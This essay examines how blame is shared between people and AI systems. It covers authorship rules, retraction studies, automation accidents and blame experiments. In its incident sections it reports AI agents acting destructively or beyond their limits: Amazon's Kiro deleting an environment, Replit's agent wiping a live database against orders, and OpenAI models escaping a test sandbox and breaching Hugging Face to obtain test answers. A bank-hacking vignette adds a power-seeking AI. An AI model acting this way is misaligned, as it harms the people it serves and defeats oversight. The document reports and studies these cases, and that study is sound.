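Robert Braun, a researcher at the Austrian institute IHS, has suggested a supplement called CRediT-AI. According to the IHS's *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility*, he thinks stating that "AI was used" is no longer enough, and wants teams to specify where AI shaped each human contribution. Under this proposal, Lund would have had to disclose under "Formal analysis" that an agent chose which patients to exclude, and a referee might well have asked about that.

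The ICMJE also relies on disclosure. In January 2026 it added a section on AI to its recommendations (ICMJE, 2026). Under its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors may not list an AI system as an author, and anyone who uses one should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. They should disclose help with writing in the acknowledgements, and help with data collection, analysis or figures in the methods section. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* bars chatbots from authorship because a chatbot can't answer for whether a paper is accurate, sound and original. It also allows editors in some circumstances to treat a failure to disclose AI use as misconduct.

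Lund takes the AI's share of the blame, as the engineer does in the database case, whereas a screenwriter who reworks an AI draft gets the AI's share of the credit. The ICMJE holds "humans" responsible for AI-assisted material without specifying which ones. Under its fourth condition of authorship, Ruiz and Osei must also make sure that someone investigates, but the rules don't determine how much a professor is at fault for letting a student hand the analysis to an agent and asking no questions. Whether one named person should answer for everything an agent does is a separate question.

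Disclosure also depends on authors' honesty. ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* warns editors that authors may not admit to using AI even when asked. If Lund didn't mention the agent, neither the journal nor her co-authors would learn of it from the contributor statement.

### Can readers trust the statements?

The same problem affects the whole record, because contributors describe their own work and have careers at stake. A professor who did nothing can claim "Supervision", and editors are unlikely to find out. Gift authorship, in which a team lists an author who did not earn it, existed long before CRediT, and under CRediT the team only has to assign that person a role as well.

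McNutt, Bradford and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in authors' contributions and responsibilities to promote integrity in scientific publication*, argue that a contribution statement confirmed as the team finishes the manuscript is likely to be more accurate than one reconstructed years later for a promotion or a prize. That is a reasonable expectation about memory, but not a measurement of how often such statements are wrong. An investigator also has a practical reason to prefer the early record, because the team wrote it before they knew whether the paper would bring them praise or trouble.

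Researchers have compared contribution statements with author order. U-CHASS (2026), a research group in Granada, reports large differences between disciplines, which suggest that an author's position in the list may misrepresent what they did. This is a good argument for publishing contribution statements, but the comparison doesn't test whether the statements are true because it assumes they are.

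### Settling disputes at the National Institutes of Health

Since editors will not arbitrate, some institutions have created their own procedures. *Using the contributor role taxonomy (CRediT) as a tool* (Partin and Hosseini, 2025) describes how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) handles disputes among scientists in its own laboratories. About a dozen arise each year. In roughly half, the co-authors want help reaching an agreement, and in the rest they ask for a formal ruling. About three-quarters of all cases end within a few months.

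The informal stage can last up to three months unless everyone agrees to extend it. The senior or corresponding author keeps the final say, which is awkward when the complaint is about that person. Junior researchers may also lack the vocabulary or the confidence to argue their case. Anyone in the dispute can end this stage at any time by emailing the institution's research integrity officer.

A neutral fact-finder then gathers evidence, and can interview the disputants and outside experts and read drafts, emails, research proposals and laboratory records. Each disputant also fills in a spreadsheet that lists and defines the 14 CRediT roles, recording what every team member did. This may be the first time the two sides have described the work in the same terms.

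A second spreadsheet lists every figure in the paper. The disputants enter who acquired, analysed and interpreted the data behind each one, sometimes with dates. People at the NIH generally expect someone who contributed to more figures, or to more important ones, to have a more prominent place among the authors. The dates matter when somebody leaves halfway through. According to Partin and Hosseini, a scientist who designed the project and then left will probably rank below colleagues who then collected and analysed the data and wrote the first draft. The Guild's rule for an original screenplay, by contrast, favours whoever wrote first.

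A senior scientific manager, called the deciding official, reads the fact-finder's report and makes a binding decision. Usually the official either confirms the draft's author list or changes it as the complainant asked, so nobody has to calculate shares. If the authors ignore the decision, the NIH can ask the journal to withdraw, correct or retract the paper.

Unlike the Guild's arbiters, the NIH's deciding official is a manager in the organisation whose staff are in dispute, and can draw on testimony about conversations and unrecorded work. An inquiry into harm would need such testimony, because a hurried approval or an ignored warning may leave little trace in the finished product, but it would also need a judge with less of a stake in the outcome than a manager has.

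Partin and Hosseini reject numerical scoring of CRediT roles because the value of a contribution depends on the project. They also reject counting roles, since someone who spent a year collecting data may hold one role while a colleague who did a few days' work holds five. They add that the taxonomy can't settle who is responsible for the overall integrity of a paper. "Supervision" comes closest, but research groups interpret it in different ways. So even in an institution that takes CRediT seriously, the roles help divide credit but don't identify a guarantor.

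Their evidence that the method works is their own experience using it. Partin works for the NIH office that oversees this research, and Hosseini has helped to promote CRediT. They suggest that others test whether the method leads to more consistent decisions. This would require comparing disputes settled with and without it, which could take a long time with a dozen cases a year.

### Who pays when a paper is retracted?

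When a journal retracts a paper, it publicly withdraws it as unreliable. The consequences for the paper's authors are a rough test of whether blame follows contributions. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientists tend to credit a team's success to its most eminent member. He called this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have plenty receive more. In *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, Jin, Jones and colleagues (2018) asked who loses when a team's work turns out to be wrong.

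The researchers could not observe blame directly, so they counted citations to each author's papers from before the retraction. Those papers had not changed, so a fall in citations suggests that other scientists had come to trust the author less. The sample covers 276 team-written papers and 732 authors who each had a single retraction between 1993 and 2009. It leaves out cases where the authors reported the error themselves. For each of 12,290 earlier papers, the researchers found two others from the same field and year with closely matching citations up to the retraction, then compared their citations afterward.

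Earlier papers by the average author lost 10.8 per cent of their yearly citations. Authors in the top tenth for eminence lost little or nothing. Ordinary authors lost the most when a co-author was eminent, and the least when their co-authors were newcomers with no earlier publications. If all their co-authors had been newcomers, ordinary authors would have avoided an estimated 88 per cent of the loss. The study could not measure the effect on newcomers, because they had no earlier papers to lose citations.

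Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which readers do not know who made the mistake and infer this from reputation. Each scientist is either careful or careless, and a paper is false if any contribution to it is false. If two authors' contributions are false with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the paper is false with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Suppose that one in 100 contributions by a careful scientist is false, and one in ten by a careless one. Readers are 95 per cent sure that Ruiz is careful. They know little about Lund and put her chances at 50 per cent. Leaving Osei out for simplicity, a false paper is then about 4.6 times as likely if Lund is careless as if she is careful (11.3 per cent against 2.4). For Ruiz the ratio is only 2.3, and she started with a far better reputation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence,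 gives these results:

| What readers know | Chance that Ruiz is careful | Chance that Lund is careful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong yet | 95% | 50% |
| The paper is false | 89% | 18% |
| The fault was in Ruiz's part alone | 66% | 52% |
| The fault was in Lund's part alone | 95% | 9% |

If Lund had written the paper with someone as little known as herself, the retraction would have left her at 30 per cent instead of 18. Having an eminent co-author makes things worse for Lund because readers find it hard to believe that Ruiz was at fault. Although nobody in this model acts maliciously or unreasonably, Lund takes most of the blame for a mistake Ruiz made unless readers can find out whose part of the paper contained it.

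Jin and colleagues tested in two ways whether junior authors lose more citations because they do more of the work in which errors occur. First, they took account of each author's position in the list, which in many sciences roughly indicates who led the project and who did the experiments. This made little difference. Then they looked at authors who became eminent between the flawed paper's publication and its retraction, judged by their number of publications or by the h-index, a combined measure of papers and citations. These authors lost few citations, if any. Since their reputations had changed but their part in the paper could not have, this result is hard to square with the idea that blame follows contributions.

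The researchers also examined groups of retracted papers with a single author in common, which made the culprit obvious. That author lost many citations, and being eminent gave no detectable protection. The co-authors' earlier papers gained citations, possibly because the scandal drew attention to them.

This helps explain an apparently contrary result from 2017, when Azoulay and colleagues reported that eminent scientists can suffer especially harsh penalties after a retraction for fraud or misconduct. Jin and colleagues point out that the 2017 study mostly followed one author per retraction, the principal investigator, in cases where it was usually clear who was to blame. Eminent scientists have more reputation to lose, but they seem to lose it only when others know they were responsible.

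A contributor statement might therefore protect an innocent junior author by directing attention to the right part of the work. The study can't be used to test this, because CRediT came into use six years after the last of these retractions. Nobody seems to have compared retracted papers that had such statements with ones that did not. Even when a list of roles identifies who did the analysis, a journal still has to establish that the analysis was at fault. In the heart-drug case, better information about who did what would make matters worse for Lund, at least until readers learned about the agent and about the professor who asked no questions.

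### Earlier collaborators

Publicly naming a guilty scientist does not keep blame off innocent collaborators. *Guilt by association* (Hussinger and Pellens, 2019) examines 36 cases in which the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct inquiries in federally funded health research, found a scientist guilty. The Office publishes the culprit's name and details of the offence. The study compares 856 people who had written papers with one of these scientists in the five years before the finding, but had no part in the work under investigation, with 1,149 collaborators of scientists who held similar grants and had no such finding against them.

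After the finding, the innocent collaborators' papers received 8 to 9 per cent fewer citations than those of the comparison group, even though the count excluded papers they had written with the offender. Citations fell by 34 per cent for the least-cited quarter of collaborators and by 20 per cent for the next quarter, while the most-cited quarter had no significant loss. Hussinger and Pellens attribute the losses to stigma that spreads to people merely because they once worked with the offender.

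That seems to conflict with the finding that innocent co-authors gain citations when the culprit is obvious. The results may partly differ because the researchers counted different papers. Jin and colleagues followed papers that already existed, while the main measure in *Guilt by association* includes papers that the collaborators wrote after the scandal, so some of the fall could reflect weaker or less visible new work. The collaborators did not publish any less, which suggests they had not given up, but their new papers may not have been as good. The fall also began in the year before the official finding. Hussinger and Pellens suspect rumours were the cause, which is plausible, although the two groups may already have been diverging for other reasons.

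The two studies also differ on the effect of eminent colleagues. In the retractions that Jin and colleagues examined, ordinary scientists fared worse when they had an eminent co-author. In the misconduct cases, links to culprits in the less-cited half harmed collaborators, while links to a well-known culprit had no significant effect. The model in which readers work out who made the mistake does not obviously predict this result, because the office had already told readers who was at fault. But in both studies, the scientists with the weakest reputations lost the most.

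Citations may understate the harm to researchers whose papers are retracted. Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023) found in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* that these researchers often leave scientific publishing, especially if they are less experienced. Studies of citations to earlier work barely reflect the loss of a doctoral student who leaves after one retraction.

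Authors who report their own mistakes do much better. In *Does Science Self-Correct?*, Clancy describes an earlier study by the team that wrote *The Reverse Matthew Effect*. The study found no detectable penalty for authors who had reported the problem themselves, but when somebody else exposed it, the authors' other papers lost about 10 per cent of their citations within a few years. Lund therefore has good reason to report the missing patients as soon as she discovers them. A scientist who discovers a collaborator's fraud has less reason to report it, because the stigma may spread to the person who does, as Hussinger and Pellens warn.

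## How does blame come to rest on the nearest human?

When an automated system fails, people tend to blame whoever was operating it, much as readers of a failed scientific paper tend to blame the author with the weakest reputation when nobody knows whose mistake it was. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside.

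Elish, an anthropologist, argues that automation moves control away from operators and towards the people who design and manage the system, while law and public opinion still treat the operator as the one in charge. Under American aviation rules, for example, the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. That wording has stayed the same for decades, although autopilots now do most of the flying. Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer and that operators make real mistakes, but she objects that their share of the blame is larger than the share of control they had.

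### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

In March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the cooling system while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but then a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank. That tank was full, so they concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

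Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made it worse. But managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. The President's commission on the accident described these wider problems and recommended better control rooms. Yet it wrote that the equipment was good enough for the accident to have been a minor incident "except for human failures". The missing gauge was as much a cause as the operators' decision under Thompson's test of causation, because they would probably have left the pumps on if they had had a correct reading.

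Thirty years later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 on its way from Brazil to France. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers stopped protecting the plane against a stall, in which the wings meet the air too steeply to hold the plane up. One of the junior pilots wrongly pulled the nose up. The wings' angle to the air soon became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The two pilots were moving their control sticks in opposite directions, and neither could feel what the other was doing. All 228 people on board died.

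French investigators listed faults in the design and crew training alongside the pilots' errors, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the sensor problem and begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. CNN mentioned this in the second half of its story.

The way regulators certify autopilots helps explain why only the pilots seemed to be at fault. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. It can meet this standard even when it hands over a confusing situation at a very bad moment, so the failure appears to be the pilot's.

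Elish chose these accidents to illustrate a pattern, and she judges what the public believed mainly from press coverage, so we can't infer from these cases how often operators take more blame than they deserve. In both cases the official investigators gave a fuller account than the headlines did, which suggests that a careful inquiry can correct the first impression, at least for those who read the report.

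### The Uber test car

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road with her bicycle. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The first headlines reported that the car had killed a pedestrian. Attention turned to Vasquez after the release of video that showed her looking down just before the impact. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief had told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charges against Vasquez.

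The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, issued a preliminary report two months later. According to Elish, the report described two software failures: Uber's system had not recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time, did not work while Uber's software was driving.

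In its final report in November 2019, the NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its safety drivers poorly and done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation. It attributed these failings to the company's poor safety culture. Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

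In March 2019, prosecutors decided there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could have watched the road. But Uber had left her alone in a job where inattention was predictable, and had done little to detect it. By Thompson's standard for probable mistakes, some of Uber's managers were at fault too, but only Vasquez was prosecuted.

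### Why the operator?

The operator's act comes last, and there is often a record of it. Investigators had video of Vasquez's face in the final seconds, but not of the meetings in which people at Uber decided how the car would brake. In the database case, the engineer's approval comes immediately before the deletion. The operations manager may have granted the write access months earlier, and someone has to look for that decision.

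People are also bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. Elish draws on decades of research in which pilots' awareness generally fell as automation increased, and their skills faded when seldom used. An operator who has to take over within seconds is therefore least prepared when she has to act. Google's designers decided they could not reasonably solve this problem in their self-driving cars, and gave up on having a car hand over to a human in difficult situations. Companies that keep the handover rely on people to do something they do poorly, and can then treat a lapse as the operator's personal failing.

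An approver has a similar problem with time. Medsker and Virmani argue that reviewers need to know why an agent proposes an action, what data it used and whether anyone can reverse the result, and need enough time to think about it. They believe most systems offer only a checkbox, but cite no survey. Reading the agent's 400 database changes at two minutes each would have taken the engineer more than 13 hours, removing much of the reason for using an agent. A firm can formally require careful review but organise the work so that nobody has time for it.

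After a failure, the organisations involved usually have the best information and the first chance to publish it. News coverage of Three Mile Island relied on press releases from the plant's management, the governor's office and the nuclear regulator, while management and the regulator were hiding the extent of the damage. First accounts can last a long time. In a television documentary 20 years later, a local journalist was still saying that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

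Finally, a sign-off records who approved an action. In 2015 Tesla proposed that drivers approve each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal. The click might remind a driver to check the mirror, but it also turns the software's manoeuvre into the driver's decision. Medsker and Virmani think required approvals often shield companies from liability, because after an accident the company can blame the person who should have said no.

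### Answering for the machine at work

These mechanisms also operate in ordinary offices. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in the United States for about 90 minutes each. The six doctors among them used AI for advice and kept the final decision. The five bank workers had to tell customers whether an automated system had approved their loans. Lee and colleagues call the bank workers "explainers-of-record" because customers demanded reasons from them for decisions they had not made and often could not explain.

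A loan officer described two friends in very similar circumstances who applied for loans. The AI system approved one and rejected the other, and he could only say that he was sorry. Two branch managers knew of customers whose bankruptcies had followed a natural disaster or trouble with medical insurance. The managers thought the system had missed this context, but they had little opportunity to add it. Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers still have to answer for outcomes that the AI now has the authority to decide.

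The other five interviewees had AI systems that scheduled their work or made recommendations they were expected to follow. They had to explain themselves only when they departed from the system. A recruiting director said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". This gives people a reason to approve what the system proposes even when they have doubts, since anyone who overrules it and turns out to be wrong has no excuse.

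The study is small, and because all the explainers-of-record worked in finance, Lee and colleagues cannot separate the effects of the role from those of the industry. They did not interview customers, senior decision-makers or the people who designed the systems. Having to explain a bad outcome is also different from taking the blame for it, although a customer who has lost a loan may not make the distinction.

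Some workers take on this position deliberately. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) studied a large German bank in *‘Let Me Explain’*. The bank's management gave loan decisions to an AI tool in 2017. The tool produced a page of reasons for each rejection, but the bank's loan consultants kept the screen turned away from customers and gave their own reasons. If they could not make sense of a rejection, they might cite a new income threshold or a bad credit history. They told one customer that there must be a negative entry in his credit history, and he replied that he had no outstanding debts. The consultants feared that customers would stop needing them if it became known that the tool had decided. By hiding the tool's role, they made themselves the obvious people to blame for its mistakes.

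Seed sorters at a seed company also hid the AI's role at first, and blamed rejected batches on the seeds' colour. The managers who shipped the seeds kept asking for more detail, so the sorters learned to interpret the AI's images, and the managers came to trust their explanations. Recruiters at a consumer-goods company, by contrast, showed senior managers the AI's scores from the start and presented the scores as objective, because those managers had never thought much of the recruiters' judgement.

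Mayer and colleagues think these differences arose from whether clients valued the workers' expertise and whether the two sides met often enough for the workers to learn what clients needed. That is plausible, but they compare only one organisation in each industry, and a bank differs from a seed company in many other ways. The three researchers had also collected their material for separate projects before they noticed what the cases had in common. They were studying how experts keep their authority, so they did not measure who took the blame when the AI was wrong.

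Neither study deals with long chains of tasks. *The Moral Crumple Zone*, a post on the blog SmarterArticles (2026), describes a paper in *Digital Society* that does. The paper proposes a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility diminishes with each step of an agentic workflow. The framework is conceptual, so it does not establish how often this happens. In the interviews, by contrast, responsibility collects around one worker. Both could happen in the same workflow if everyone involved feels less responsible while outsiders blame the one person they can see.

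### Amazon and the deleted environment

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, went down for 13 hours, mainly affecting customers in China. According to the Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026), engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes to the system. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

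Amazon called this "user error, not AI error". Greenberg (2026) reports that AWS, in a statement to Reuters, blamed misconfigured access controls. The company said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that AI's involvement was a coincidence because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo points out that no person made the mistake, though it concedes that a person could have.

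The two accounts are compatible on the main facts. An agent made a destructive change, and it could do so because its access was too broad. The accounts differ on which of these to call the error. "User error" is an odd description of excessive permissions unless the engineer had set them. Employees said in the same newspaper report, subtitled *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon had also set a target for 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

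After the outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review and staff training, which suggests that its procedures had been part of the problem. But according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS never published its internal report on the cause, so outsiders cannot check either account.

Amazon developed and deployed Kiro and employed the engineer. It also sells Kiro to other companies, whose engineers can fix their permissions more easily than they can fix an agent's judgement. Amazon therefore had a commercial reason to prefer the explanation it gave, although that does not make the explanation false.

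Medsker and Virmani go too far when they call the case a textbook moral crumple zone, in which the engineer absorbed liability for a failure that no human could have prevented. Narrower permissions or a second approval might well have prevented the failure, and there seems to be no public evidence that Amazon named or punished the engineer. Calling the failure "user error" put the blame on an anonymous employee and drew attention away from whoever had decided how much access agents should have.

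A similar dispute arose over later outages. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that, according to CNBC, someone deleted the reference to AI before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI, that AI was not the cause, and that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. Amazon's explanation still began with a user, but the company also admitted a fault in its systems.

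### When the machine takes the blame

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had done it. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities in an isolated environment. The models got out and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers.

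OpenAI's account attributes nearly everything to the models, which it describes as "hyperfocused" on the test and going to "extreme lengths" for a narrow goal. It mentions the company's own decisions mostly as background. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had deliberately left its usual safeguards off to measure the most the models could do. That is a legitimate reason, but these decisions made safety depend on the isolation, which failed. Some of the press also focused on the models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the models had "escaped their sandbox", as if the story were mainly about a breakout.

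Medsker and Virmani, who do not discuss this incident, want any report that blames "autonomous behavior" to specify the human decisions that gave the system its permissions. OpenAI would then have to say who approved a test without the usual safeguards, who judged the isolation adequate, and who was supposed to be monitoring the test.

Critics also complained about how little OpenAI had disclosed. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's short update. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the incident would raise questions about liability and disclosure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. He was probably right, but OpenAI could still have been careless.

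In August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier, and that its investigation had found evidence that its own training may have contributed. Both facts shift responsibility back towards OpenAI, since it trained the models and could have acted on the warnings. The company had not escaped blame altogether, because it had identified the models as its own within days and had asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess what they did. But for five weeks, the account available to the public presented the models as the main culprits.

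### Which pattern is more likely?

Nobody seems to have compared first accounts with later findings across a large number of incidents, so any answer must rest on a few well-known cases. They suggest that blame depends partly on whether a particular person was visibly in charge when things went wrong. The Amazon case involved an engineer with permissions, while in the OpenAI case the models were working through a test on their own, and no individual operator appears in the company's account. Coverage of the Uber crash shifted toward the driver within days, once a video of the driver was available.

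Blame also depends on whether the operator could have known something was wrong. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses while its display indicated to the technicians that it had delivered nothing. The *New York Times* blamed a computer mistake in its headline. Elish uses this case as her counterexample, and adds that the story became public nearly two years after the first overdose. By then, months of inquiry had placed the fault with the manufacturer. An operator is most likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public and there has been no time to investigate.

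The nearest human fares better if he can give his own account in public. In 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it wiped a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it not to touch live data. Lemkin, a customer with a large audience, described the episode publicly, and Replit's chief executive responded by announcing new safeguards. An Amazon engineer could hardly have done the same without risking his job.

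Companies may also choose the explanation that does less damage to what they sell. Amazon wants customers to trust Kiro with their systems, so a user's mistake is less awkward for the company than an agent's. OpenAI described the intrusion as evidence of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. Admitting that a model was too capable is embarrassing, but it also advertises the model. This is speculation about motives, and both companies may have published what they believed.

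What people call an AI system before anything goes wrong may affect whom they later blame. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, studied more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers described an AI system as an employee, managers assigned 9 percentage points less accountability for errors to individuals and 8 points more to the AI. They also found 18 per cent fewer errors, so the label seems to have made them check the AI's work less carefully as well as feel less responsible for it.

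## How do onlookers divide credit and blame between people and AI?

Real incidents differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which detail led people to blame the operator or the machine. Psychologists and legal scholars have tried to find out by inventing short cases, called vignettes, changing one detail at a time, and asking people who is at fault.

### The same act by a person and by an AI

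Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people in Britain and the United States about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides on its own to hack into bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. On average, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45 on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated each separately, so the two numbers did not have to add up to 100.

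The researchers then varied how much the AI decided, using about 160 new participants. When Brown told it to get the money by hacking the bank, his blame rose to 87 and the AI's was only 47. When the AI also set the goal, reasoning that money would give it influence, its blame was 73, compared with 74 when it had chosen only the means. Participants blamed the AI more when it had chosen the crime, but they did not judge it more harshly for seeking power.

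In a third study, the AI gave the instruction and a person hacked the bank. Combining both studies shows how much blame people and AI systems received for the same conduct:

| Conduct | Blame if a person did it | Blame if an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the bank on instructions | 87 | 47 |
| Only told the other to get money | 50 | 26 |
| Was told to get money and chose to hack the bank | 94 | 74 |

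Participants blamed the person more in every row. When the instruction was only to get money, most of the blame went to whoever carried out the hack, human or AI. But the hacker had also chosen the crime, so this result doesn't show whether participants were blaming the choice or the act. The versions with an explicit order to hack separate the two. An AI that obeyed the order received less blame than the person who gave it, so acting last isn't enough to draw most of the blame. A person who obeyed an AI received more blame than the AI, presumably because people can refuse. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw an AI under orders as having little autonomy.

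In the database case, the engineer approved the agent's plan but didn't order it to delete live records. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, comes closer to that situation. It describes two experiments, with 780 people in total, in which an AI system wrongly gives a hospital patient low priority and the patient dies. In one version a nurse has to authorise the system's decisions, while in another the nurse only has to step in when necessary. Participants held the nurse about equally responsible in both. This distinction matters a lot to lawyers and regulators, but it seems to matter little to onlookers. The engineer might have received just as much blame if the retailer had asked them to watch the agent and interrupt it when necessary, rather than approve its plans.

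### Who else is in the story?

The original bank story did not mention the AI's developer. Carro and Lagnado added one that had either skipped its security tests or released the AI after tests showed that it could attack banks. Participants considered the developer a major cause of the losses. They also gave Brown lower ratings than before, even though he had now also left the AI unsupervised. The drop was larger when he had asked only for money. Their ratings of the AI barely changed. When the developer had ignored its own tests, participants thought it was best able to foresee the harm, but they still put more blame on Brown, who had ordered the crime.

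Brown also received less blame when the story divided the AI's work between a language model that planned the hack and a separate software tool that carried it out. When he had asked only for money, his blame was 28 in this version, compared with 50 when the story described a single AI system. His own actions were the same in both versions, and participants could blame everyone as much as they liked. Many participants seem to have assumed that adding another responsible party reduces the responsibility of the rest, which Kiener denies.

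In the hospital experiments, by contrast, participants held the IT staff and board more responsible when the system was badly designed, but held the nurse no less responsible. The results may differ because the staff and board appeared in every version of the hospital story and only their conduct changed, whereas the bank's developer was a new character. If so, having other parties on the list may reduce the operator's share of responsibility more than evidence against them does. This is a guess, because the stories also differ in the kind of harm and in the operator's duties.

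### Cars and conversations

Earlier experiments seem to disagree about whether people are more lenient towards machines. *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) described pedestrians killed by cars controlled jointly by a person and a machine. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the person. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers et al., 2022) found that participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash. This comes close to demonstrating Elish's moral crumple zone experimentally.

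But Carro and Lagnado also list several studies in which people judged the machine more harshly. Franklin and colleagues (2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, and Brailsford and colleagues (2025) found that people often held AI systems more responsible in everyday collaboration. In a moral dilemma that Malle and colleagues (2015) devised, participants blamed a robot more than a person for refusing to sacrifice one life to save several.

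The car studies conflict less than they seem to, because Awad and colleagues asked participants to judge two drivers of the same car, while Franklin and colleagues compared a car driving itself with a person driving alone. Someone could expect more of an automated car than of a human driver and still think the person inside should have prevented its mistake.

In an experiment by Hohenstein and Jung (2020), participants chatted with a partner through a messaging app, which in some cases offered AI-generated replies. When the conversation went badly, participants who had the AI replies held their partner less responsible. *AI as a moral crumple zone*, the paper reporting the experiment, reverses Elish's idea. Unlike the driver of a partly automated car, the partner had no duty to supervise the AI, and the harm was only an unpleasant conversation.

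Most of these results make sense if people first ask who chose the harmful act and then who was supposed to stop it. An AI that chooses to rob a bank gets most of the blame, but a driver who is there to catch the car's errors shares the blame for them. Foresight also matters, since in the bank stories participants usually gave the most blame to whoever they thought could best foresee the losses. The developer that ignored its own tests was an exception. None of these experiments tested this whole explanation, and it was easy to construct once the results were known.

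### Who takes the AI's share?

Blaming a machine does not necessarily excuse the company that made it. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that people who emphasised the AI's own agency when explaining their judgements also blamed its developer more, while those who rejected the idea of blaming a machine tended to blame the developer less. The situation is different when people have to divide a fixed total and the AI cannot pay.

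Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each and divide fault by percentage among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that had built and deployed it. About 36 per cent assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. Participants' tendency to blame the AI was little related to how much they thought of AI systems as having minds.

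In one case that closely resembles the retailer's, a shop owner and a restaurant owner share a server. The restaurant owner gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix a slow website, and the AI deletes the shop's data without asking, at a cost of $100,000. The AI received some fault in 37 per cent of the judgements on this case.

The researchers then told participants that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three people who had started with identical percentages, in a case about a leaked manuscript, did this in three different ways:

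| | Victim | AI company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One scaled up everyone's share | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One blamed the victim and user more | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

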